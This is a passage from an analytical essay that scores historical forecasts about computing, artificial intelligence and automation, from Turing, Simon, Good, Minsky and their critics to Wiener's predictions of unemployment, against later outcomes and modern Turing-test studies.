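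Forecasting from needs did not always work. In a 1962 paper that IEEE Spectrum summarizes, CIA analyst Orrin Clotworthy described how intelligence agencies might use computers. He was right that they could map who knew whom. He also speculated that by 2000 a computer might act as a "stand-in brain" for a foreign leader and predict that leader's decisions, but this did not happen by then. Clotworthy thought storing the information might be difficult but getting it would be relatively easy. Storage became extremely cheap, while information about what a particular leader will decide is still hard to get.

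### Bush on long-range missiles

Five months after the memex article, Bush told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city was "impossible for many years". He said that nobody in the world knew how to build one and that Americans could leave it out of their thinking. In August 1957 a Soviet R-7 missile flew about 3,700 miles, though its dummy warhead broke up before landing. The United States put its own long-range missiles into service in 1959.

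Bush's forecast is not clearly false, because he gave no date and twelve years may count as "many". His advice was worse, because missile programs take about a decade and a government that ignored the subject in 1945 risked being late. He was right that nobody knew how to do it at the time. Germany's V-2 had a range of about 200 miles and often missed its target by several miles, and the atomic bombs of 1945 weighed over four tons.

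Bush's reasoning about long-range missiles failed because he assumed the bomb they carried would stay the same. By 1954 American physicists expected hydrogen bombs light enough for a missile and so powerful that a miss of a few miles would hardly matter. That year a committee under von Neumann concluded that a long-range missile was practicable and urgent. Bush had judged a complete missile design by the parts available in 1945, although he had assumed that engineers would solve all of the memex's storage and selection problems and had set no date for their doing so.

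## Forecasts of machines that think, and the doubters

When Turing forecast a computer with a billion digits of storage, he also predicted that people would write programs able to pass for human in a short conversation. Programs were harder to forecast than hardware because nobody could measure how far a program was from thinking, whereas Moore could count the components on a chip. Several founders of artificial intelligence gave dates anyway, most of them much too early. Their critics were usually right about the dates, but some also said that machines would never do what the founders predicted, and those claims held up poorly.

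### Turing's conversation test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling them apart after five minutes of questioning.

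Turing's standard for success was higher than the one in this forecast, which writers often report as saying that a machine would "pass the Turing test" by 2000. His standard was whether interrogators would be wrong as often as when they try to tell a man from a woman and the man is pretending to be a woman. In a BBC discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", and Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses this answer to correct the popular version.

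Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his forecast. He began with estimates that the brain stores between $10^{10}$ and $10^{15}$ binary digits, and guessed that thinking uses only a small part of this, so that $10^9$ would be enough for the game. Computers already had parts that worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce

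$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

digits, if they never threw anything away. He hoped for a quicker method, which was to build a simple "child machine" that could learn, and then teach it.

Good evidence that machines had reached 30 percent came in 2023, from an easier version of the game in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a more controlled experiment, in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real people 67 percent of the time.

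Jones and Bergen (2026) then ran Turing's full game, with a person and a machine side by side, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. When they told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73 percent of five-minute games. With minimal instructions, it was picked in only 36 percent, still above Turing's figure. In a repeat with fifteen-minute games, the newer GPT-5 was picked in 59 percent. Turing's timing ratio is about 1.5 whether we use the 2023 result or the 2025 one.

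Turing's 30 percent was a low bar, at least with today's judges. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 23 percent of the five-minute games, and 27 percent among participants recruited online. Some interrogators judged it human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. At a 2014 contest, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges. Proudfoot denies that it passed the Turing test, and she is right by Turing's standard for passing, but the result exceeded the 30 percent in his forecast. If that contest counts, the ratio is 1.3.

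Turing's 1952 forecast that machines would need 100 years to pass his test now looks too cautious. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask anything they liked, and machines passed after 73 years. But Turing might have wanted experts to question the machine for hours, in which case the forecast is still open.

Turing was right that engineers would need a learning machine, but his estimate of the storage required was much too low. Llama 3.1, which won 56 percent of the five-minute games, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the billion digits he thought sufficient. A smaller model might also have succeeded, but nobody has shown that a billion digits are enough.

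He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In 2000 many people would still have contradicted them. Even now, according to *RogueAI* (2026), few researchers regard success at the imitation game as robust evidence of intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves think the game mainly tests whether a machine seems human. Their interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic.

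### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon gave the most specific forecasts of the period at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. The published speech, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), makes four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. Conversable Economist reprints the predictions but leaves out the words after "qualitative statements", which makes the one about psychology look almost certain to come true.

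None of the four forecasts came true by November 1967, so the hit rate is zero. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, which gives a timing ratio of 4. Simon accepted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. The entry misreports the forecast as one about beating a grandmaster, which a computer first did in tournament play in 1988.

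The score for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. If that counts, the ratio is 3.9, but the result mattered to few mathematicians. The proofs produced with AI in 2026 were clearly important. In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in "The Mathocalypse", OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In November came a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If only results like these count, the ratio is 6.9. People had posed all of these questions, so "discover" still fits less well than "prove".

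Nobody can score the prediction about music precisely. From the late 1980s, David Cope's composing program impressed some listeners with pieces in the style of Bach, but critics disagreed about their value. The prediction about psychology failed. Many psychologists began to describe the mind as processing information, but few wrote their theories as programs. Simon never gave up the idea. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him insisting that a program simulating human thought is a psychological theory, with the same standing as the equations of physics.

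Simon did not give up the predictions either. In 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport asked him where he had published the one about chess. In their email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

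This defense is fair about the direction of the forecasts for chess and theorems, but it does not excuse the dates, because a chess champion took forty years to arrive. The reasoning behind the forecasts is also open to doubt. Simon expected programs to play well by thinking somewhat as people do, and he was disappointed that Deep Blue instead examined about 200 million positions a second. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later built chess computers, recalls in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* that he laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess".

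### Good's moving date and Minsky's generation

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, changed his forecast several times. Muehlhauser tracked down the original texts. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5 (13 to 30 years), if people built one within a century at all. He expected the machine to then design a better one, and an "explosion" of progress to follow. In 1962 he expected all this by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

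In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. In 1970 he put the date at about 1994, give or take ten years. His estimate in 1962 had been 1978, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Good deserves credit for giving ranges and, in 1965, a rough probability, but his ranges were too narrow. "More probable than not" means over 50 percent, and no such machine existed by 2000, so the 1965 forecast has a Brier score above 0.25.

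Good argued in 1962 that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. Engineers have not followed this order. Computers beat the world chess champion long before any robot could cross rough ground as well as a lizard.

In 1961, when he was 33, Marvin Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". The word "may" makes this nearly impossible to refute, but it had not happened when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was firmer, writing that he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is 25 or 30 years, so he was predicting this for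 the 1990s. By 2026, machines could converse, write software and prove famous theorems, and it was at least arguable that few areas of intellect remained outside their realm.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome by December 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a machine wins 30 percent of five-minute tests | About 2000 | Yes, by 2023 to 2025 | 1.5 |
| Turing, 1952: a machine has a chance in an unrestricted test | 2052 or later | Yes, if fifteen-minute tests count | 0.7, or still open |
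| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 3.9 or 6.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music that critics value | 1967 | Disputed | At least 3 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychological theories as programs | 1967 | No | At least 6.9 |
| Good, 1959: useful artificial brain | 1979 | Early 2020s, if chatbots count | At least 3.2 |
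| Good, 1962: machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Not yet | At least 4.0 |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Not yet | At least 1.7 |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | Not yet | At least 2.3 |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass us | Within his lifetime | Not by his death in 2016 | At least 1.2 |
| Minsky, 1967: few areas of intellect beyond machines | 1992 to 1997 | Arguably by the mid-2020s | About 2 or more |

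The machine Turing predicted arrived about 25 years late, and the chess champion Simon predicted arrived about 30 years late, but Turing was forecasting further ahead, so his error was smaller relative to the length of his forecast.

### Why quick progress looked likely

Simon and Newell had a working program, the Logic Theorist, which they had written with the programmer J. C. Shaw. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. It worked backward from a theorem toward statements it already had, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which steps to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. In *Problem-Solving*, Lewis quotes the 1956 letter in which Simon told Russell about the work.

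In his speech Simon listed other early successes. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois had composed counterpoint that a competent judge called interesting. Simon warned that such programs were "still very few". But he concluded that computers could now deal with ill-structured problems, in which the goal is vague or no reliable method exists, and that their range would grow until it matched that of the human mind.

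In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall that the young AI researchers thought a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behavior. If so, chess seemed to be a shortcut, since researchers could find those principles there as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add that someone could have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

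*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop and concludes that the optimism was reasonable at the time. The four organizers, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing calculations that had required highly trained people, so it was natural to suppose that understanding English, which any child can do, would be easier. Researchers saw only later that the reverse is often true. However, the organizers could have been more suspicious of their hardware. IBM's 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such machines to think had to believe that most of the brain's capacity was wasted.

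Armstrong and colleagues also call the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong, which is too harsh. The organizers wrote that ten people could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems in a summer, not that they would solve any of them. Newell and Simon arrived at the workshop with the Logic Theorist.

The weak point in the forecasts was the assumption that what worked in a small program would work in a large one. The Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the *first-step fallacy*, the mistake of treating success on a simple version of a problem as the start of steady progress toward the full solution. Machine translation is a clear example. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. The project's leader, Léon Dostert, said that computers might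 be able to translate texts across whole fields within three to five years. But with a larger vocabulary, most words have several meanings and most sentences have several possible structures, and the six rules offered little help in choosing among them.

### Search and combinatorial explosion

In games and proofs, the trouble with moving from small problems to large ones is easy to calculate. If a player has $b$ possible moves in each position, and a program looks $d$ moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, the program has to examine

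$$N = b^d$$

final positions. Chess has about 30 possible moves in a typical position. A program can use heuristics to keep only the most plausible ones, and Alex Bernstein's chess program, which ran on an IBM 704 in 1957, kept seven.

| Moves ahead | Positions with all 30 moves | Positions with 7 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 49 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 2,401 |
| 6 | 729 million | 117,649 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 5.8 million |

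A machine that examined 1,000 positions a second would need 13.5 minutes to look at every possibility four moves ahead, and almost 21 years to look eight moves ahead. This growth is called a combinatorial explosion. Bernstein's program looked four moves ahead in about eight minutes, but it played weakly because it discarded 23 moves out of 30, sometimes including the best one.

Faster computers improve a chess program's search depth slowly. A program that examines $N$ positions, with $b$ legal moves in each, can look ahead $d = \log N / \log b$ moves. Since $b$ is about 30, searching one move further takes a machine thirty times faster, or about ten years of progress if speed doubles every two years. Programmers later found ways to skip moves that could not change the result, which at best doubles the depth. With perfect skipping, a machine as fast as Deep Blue could look twelve moves ahead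 in about seven seconds. Computers therefore eventually succeeded at chess through better search and forty years of hardware improvements. A whole game of 80 moves has about $30^{80}$, or $10^{118}$, possible lines, too many for any computer ever to search.

Scientists already knew that exhaustive search could take too long. Newman said in the 1952 broadcast that he could quickly write a routine to analyze chess completely, but that it would take "thousands of millions of years" to run. Turing replied that this question of time would involve "all the real technical difficulty". The Dartmouth organizers also knew that exhaustive search was hopeless. Simon and his colleagues thought heuristics were the answer. The Logic Theorist was evidence for this, but only for short proofs in one part of logic.

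The same arithmetic weakens an objection to Turing's test. Shannon and McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine could pass without thinking, by looking up its replies in a complete table of possible conversations. Such a machine is possible in principle, but nobody could build it, because the table would need $10^{24}$ entries even if a conversation had eight messages and each could take only a thousand forms.

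Understanding a newspaper story is harder to program than chess, which has fixed rules, a clear winner and a list of legal moves to search. Daniel Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, found it in "explosive growth", but he recalled that a few years later the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

### How much hype there was

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. The reporter, Brad Darrach, was unreliable in other ways. He called Turing "Ronald",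 misspelled the name of the article's robot, and wrote that it could explore the moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team never demonstrated anything for him.

Minsky later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could not trace that line back further than 1977, so it may not describe what either man thought in 1970. The denial also applies only to the forecast of three to eight years, and Minsky himself had written "within a generation" three years before the article.

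Other quotations also look less extreme in context. When Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, he expected people to keep many of the jobs. Licklider allowed up to 500 years for his partnership between people and computers. Although a few vocal people have come to represent the whole field, most early papers on AI gave no dates, and only five of the 65 forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from the field's first scientists before 1971.

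The best evidence about everyone else is a 1972 survey that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the next year. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI said when they expected machines with adult human-level intelligence.

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

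The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. Nearly three-quarters of these researchers rejected anything like the *Life* timetable. The most common answer was right, but 59 percent expected success within fifty years, and no machine had reached that level when that period ended in 2022. The survey also came after several disappointments, so we can't infer from it what the same people would have said in 1960, when expectations were probably higher. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 2006, McCarthy said that AI had turned out to be "harder than we thought".

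### Bar-Hillel and Taube on translation

Doubters, like optimists, are tempted to turn a judgment about existing programs into a law about all programs. The table separates these two kinds of claim.

| Doubter | Methods and dates of the time | Claim about lasting limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Right: good automatic translation was not near | Wrong: no imaginable program could use everyday knowledge to choose a meaning |
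| Taube, 1961 | Right that translation was failing, for poor reasons | Wrong: machines cannot learn or do what intuition does |
| Shannon, 1961 and 1963 | Right: machines smarter than people were a long way off | None |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Right: rules and search could not handle context | Wrong: digital computers were near their limit |

Bar-Hillel had been one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, the field he criticized. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for his toy box. Readers know that "pen" here means a child's enclosure because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A translation program would need such facts too, and their number is unlimited. Bar-Hillel concluded that the program would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He recommended that machines and human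 editors share the work.

Bar-Hillel was right about his own time. In 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The US government then stopped paying for translation research. But Bar-Hillel had also written that no "imaginable" program could work out what "pen" meant in his story, and today's language models do this easily. He was right about the knowledge the task required, but he had not considered that machines could acquire it by learning from enormous amounts of text, without anyone typing in an encyclopedia.

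Mortimer Taube, an American librarian, reached similar conclusions from worse arguments in a 1961 book. He claimed that machine intelligence is impossible because of Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Turing had answered this argument in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had shown the human mind to be free of such limits. Taube also argued that translation takes intuition, which computers cannot have, and he seemed to deny that machines could learn while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers. Muehlhauser stopped reading the book after four chapters. Machine translation did disappoint people in the 1960s, but Taube's book gave little reason to expect that it would.

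### Shannon's middle position

Claude Shannon gave the most accurate account of the field's prospects, perhaps because he neither predicted dates nor tried to prove that thinking machines were impossible. At a 1961 panel discussion, he accepted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He noted that computers were good at long calculations and bad at recognizing patterns and using judgment. Machines that were good at those tasks might need a different design, in which a group of components performs each function and no single component has a simple job. He thought people might find such a design very hard to invent.

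Modern neural networks resemble this description quite closely. Shannon thought the computer itself might have to change, but these networks run on digital chips. He added that within a decade engineers would almost certainly make circuits far smaller than those of 1961, and they did.

In 1963 Shannon wrote that first-rate translation would require some primitive grasp of meaning, and that this step was "rather formidable". He expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming in ten or twenty years, which was somewhat optimistic. By 1986 a rule-based program was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, but all it did was configure computer orders. He did not expect spectacular results from imitating networks of nerve cells within a decade or two, and there were none. He thought the problem of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was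 "a long way in the future", and was not sure that people would ever face it. He gave no number of years for that forecast, so it has no timing ratio, and some of his success comes from making fewer claims that could be wrong.

Pierce, who spoke on the same panel, was a little more skeptical. McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was static and almost completely false. Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. He said that with a larger memory it might even match a person's intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704.

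### Dreyfus

In 1965 RAND published a report by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, that compared AI research to alchemy. In one area of AI after another, Dreyfus saw early success lead to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that the difficulties arose because programs built from explicit rules could not think the way people do. People notice the few chess moves that matter instead of searching through thousands one at a time, and they understand an ambiguous sentence from its context, often without realizing it was ambiguous. Dreyfus argued that more rules would not help, because someone would have to specify when each rule applied.

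The AI historian Crevier, whom both Muehlhauser and Armstrong and colleagues cite, thinks that Dreyfus's report might have improved the field's work much earlier if it had been less aggressive. AI researchers mostly ignored the report, and Muehlhauser found that those who did reply often misrepresented it. Dreyfus had written that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program from MIT. The loss did not refute his claim, which was about programs in 1965, but it did show how quickly such claims become outdated.

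How well Dreyfus judged the lasting limits of computers depends on how we read him. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", that nothing could be done directly toward intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". Muehlhauser reads "digital computer" as shorthand for a computer running the rule-based programs of the day, and thinks other parts of the report make this clear. Armstrong and colleagues take the term literally, so they count the computers that have since won at chess and translated text as evidence against him. The mention of non-digital automata favors their reading, because Dreyfus would have had no reason to recommend different hardware if he had objected only to the programs. On either reading, the systems that eventually dealt with context were digital computers running programs that learn,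 so he was right about rule-based programs but wrong to doubt digital computers themselves.

Armstrong and colleagues think there was little reason in 1965 to believe Dreyfus, an outsider who contradicted the experts, although he plainly knew the research and made testable claims. Muehlhauser guesses that Dreyfus would have persuaded him after more than forty hours of study, but that he might have been swayed by the optimists after fewer than fifteen. He admits that he can't read Dreyfus's report without knowing how the next fifty years went. Similar doubts also came from inside the field. Shannon, who had helped organize the Dartmouth workshop, had already published doubts about the methods, without claiming that they applied to every future machine.

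## Forecasts of automation and unemployment

Simon and Minsky expected machines to take over most intellectual work within a few decades. Norbert Wiener expected less capable machines but greater harm, forecasting unemployment on a scale the United States had never seen. Simon thought people would keep their jobs. He was right about that, but the machines he expected were not built within the period he predicted, so the outcome is weaker evidence for his reasoning than it first appears.

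### Wiener's automatic factory

In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, 1949). A large company had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic controls. His technical recommendation would have been to build a small, cheap computer that took readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and ran the machinery. Sensors would report the results back so that the computer could correct its errors. Programmers could adapt the same computer to almost any plant, and Wiener wrote that it would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees".

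Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years. He thought large-scale unemployment might come within two years if a war took workers into the armed forces. He refused to help the company and offered his ideas to the union instead. He suggested that the union could go into the business itself and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the technology.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener argued that the first industrial revolution had replaced human muscle and that the second would replace "judgments of a low level" in offices as well as factories. Computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mainly because nearly every one was a new design, but he thought one for factory control could be built for only a few thousand. Canneries, steel-rolling mills and oil refineries already ran largely on automatic controls. He did not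 expect automation to replace workers in businesses too small to afford the equipment or in jobs where every task is different, such as those in a corner grocery or garage.

Norbert Wiener wrote that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labor, and that anyone who competes with slave labor must accept its conditions. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

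Wiener's forecast was conditional on manufacturers installing the machines wherever they expected a quick profit and leaving the public to deal with the damage. He admitted that the timing was mostly an economic question, on which he was no expert. In a passage from his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he had already called "competition" the key word, because machines would ruin workers only if society valued people by the price of their labor. An August 1950 report in the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle*, reprinted by Afflictor, also said that the slump would follow if the nation misused the machines. By 1954 Wiener had met two groups of business managers who took the danger seriously, and he wrote that he had become less pessimistic.

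### American employment after 1949

Ten to twenty years from 1949 runs to 1969. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures American employment, gives these annual figures.

| Year | People in civilian jobs | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 57.7 million | 5.9% |
| 1959 | 64.6 million | 5.5% |
| 1969 | 77.9 million | 3.5% |
| 1982 | 99.5 million | 9.7% |
| 2024 | 161.3 million | 4.0% |

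Nothing like the slump Wiener predicted happened by 1969 or for decades afterwards. The 1982 unemployment rate is the highest annual figure since the Second World War, while the usual estimate for 1933 is about 25 percent.

The Korean War, which began two months before Wiener's book came out, was a partial test of his wartime forecast, because he had specified a war with "a major power like Russia". The American armed forces more than doubled, but no automatic factories replaced the missing workers, and unemployment fell to 2.9 percent in 1953.

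Wiener was more accurate about the technology. In 1968 General Motors asked suppliers for a standard electronic controller that its engineers could reprogram for different jobs. The first one arrived in 1969, at the late end of the range he had forecast, and was close to the device he had described to Reuther. A few factories now run for long periods without workers on the floor, but car assembly plants still employ thousands of people. If the forecast was that such plants would need no workers by 1969, the timing ratio is already over 3.8. He also underestimated how cheap computers would become; even corner groceries now use them.

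National averages can hide lasting harm to particular workers. A commenter on a later study of Wiener noted that the share of American men working or looking for work had fallen from 87.5 percent in 1950 to about 70. Students, longer retirements and working wives explain part of this. But among men aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students or retired, the share fell from about 97 percent in the mid-1950s to 89 percent in 2024. Economists disagree about how much of that decline automation caused. Even if it caused all of it, a slow loss for some men would be much less than Wiener forecast.

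### Simon's 1960 essay

Simon's most quoted sentence, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", comes from his 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) misdates the sentence to 1956 and presents it as a repetition of Wiener's warning. But the longer extract in Muehlhauser shows that Simon was separating what machines could do from what employers would use them for. He expected people to keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, unfamiliar problems or dealing with people face to face.

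Simon's reason was *comparative advantage*, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous in the nineteenth century. It says that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes Simon's example, in which computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation.

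Suppose an office has 100 people and one computer. In an hour, each person can either check one page of accounts or type one letter, and the computer can either check 1,000 pages or type 100 letters.

| Who does what for an hour | Pages checked | Letters typed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer splits its time equally; people check accounts | 600 | 50 |
| The computer checks accounts; people type | 1,000 | 100 |

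The second arrangement produces more letters and accounts, although the computer is far better at typing than any person. In the time it takes to type a letter, the computer could complete ten pages of accounts, while a person could complete only one in the time they take to type a letter. People are still worth employing because the computer's time is limited and is better spent on accounts.

The example says nothing yet about pay. If the office can rent as many computers as it likes at $R$ dollars an hour, a letter typed by computer costs $R/100$. A person who types one letter an hour therefore cannot earn more than

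$$w = \frac{R}{100}$$

dollars an hour. At a rent of $100 the limit is $1, which was the American minimum wage in 1960. At $10 it is ten cents. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* summarizes Simon as holding that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity. That is true, but if machines are cheap and plentiful enough, the wage may be too low to live on. Wiener's remark about slave labor describes this case.

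Simon addressed wages in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*, and Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) works through his argument. Suppose that making one unit of a good takes $a$ hours of labor and $b$ units of the same good as capital. The wage is $w$ and the interest rate is $r$. Competition makes the cost equal to the price, so

$$wa + (1+r)b = 1, \qquad w = \frac{1-(1+r)b}{a}.$$

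If the interest rate stays the same, any invention that reduces the labor needed ($a$) or the capital needed ($b$) without raising the other must raise the wage. With $a = b = 0.5$ and interest at 10 percent, the wage is 0.9. Cutting $a$ to 0.4 raises the wage to about 1.13, and cutting $b$ to 0.4 instead raises it to 1.12.

Simon saw one exception, which was that a method that saves labor by using much more capital could make capital scarce and push up interest rates. For example, a new method might need only 0.2 hours of labor but 0.7 units of capital. At the old wage and interest rate it would cost 0.95, so producers would adopt it. If their demand for capital then drove interest up to 20 percent, the wage would fall to 0.8. The economist Ben Moll commented on the Digitopoly page that Simon's result did not hold in his work with two colleagues, which assumed that the supply of capital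 does not expand freely. Simon's argument also treats all workers as identical, so it cannot rule out losses for some of them.

Simon was wrong that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980. They still could not do many physical jobs in 2026. He had also written that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving within ten years. He was right, however, that replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" would take longer.

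| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener: a slump worse than the 1930s | 1959 to 1969 | 3.5 percent unemployment in 1969 | Wrong, unless his conditions were not met |
| Simon: machines able to do any human work | 1980 | Not by 2026 | Wrong on date; ratio at least 3.3 |
| Simon: people remain employed | 1980 | 99 million jobs, up from 66 million in 1960 | Right |

Langlois thinks the essay's forecasts about work hold up remarkably well, and employment did shift toward services, design and maintenance, as Simon expected. His illustration was less accurate, since the number of American bookkeepers grew between 1960 and 1980 while the number of stenographers fell, but he had offered its speeds of automation only as an example. His correct employment forecast also supports his theory less than it seems to, because he predicted that people would have jobs even when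 machines could do everything, and machines could still do only a little when the forecast held.

### The Triple Revolution and the automation commission

By the early 1960s many people thought Wiener's forecast was coming true. Unemployment had fallen to 2.5 percent in the boom of 1953, but only to 3.7 percent in the next boom and 4.8 percent in the one after that. The Harvard Crimson's *Toward Full Employment* blamed automation for unemployment that rose "in times of prosperity as well as recession". Wiener wrote in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

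In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Robert Theobald sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The group argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less labor. Jobs could then no longer distribute income, so the group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income as a right.

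Both sides used official figures. According to Commentary's *Automation and the State*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that technological advance had eliminated over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Skeptics answered that employment outside farming had grown by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963. Pessimists replied that private demand accounted for only about 5 percent of that growth, or some 215,000 full-time jobs in six years. Governments had hired 46 percent of the additional workers directly, while government purchases accounted for 19 percent, nonprofit institutions for 16 percent and part-time private work for 14 percent.

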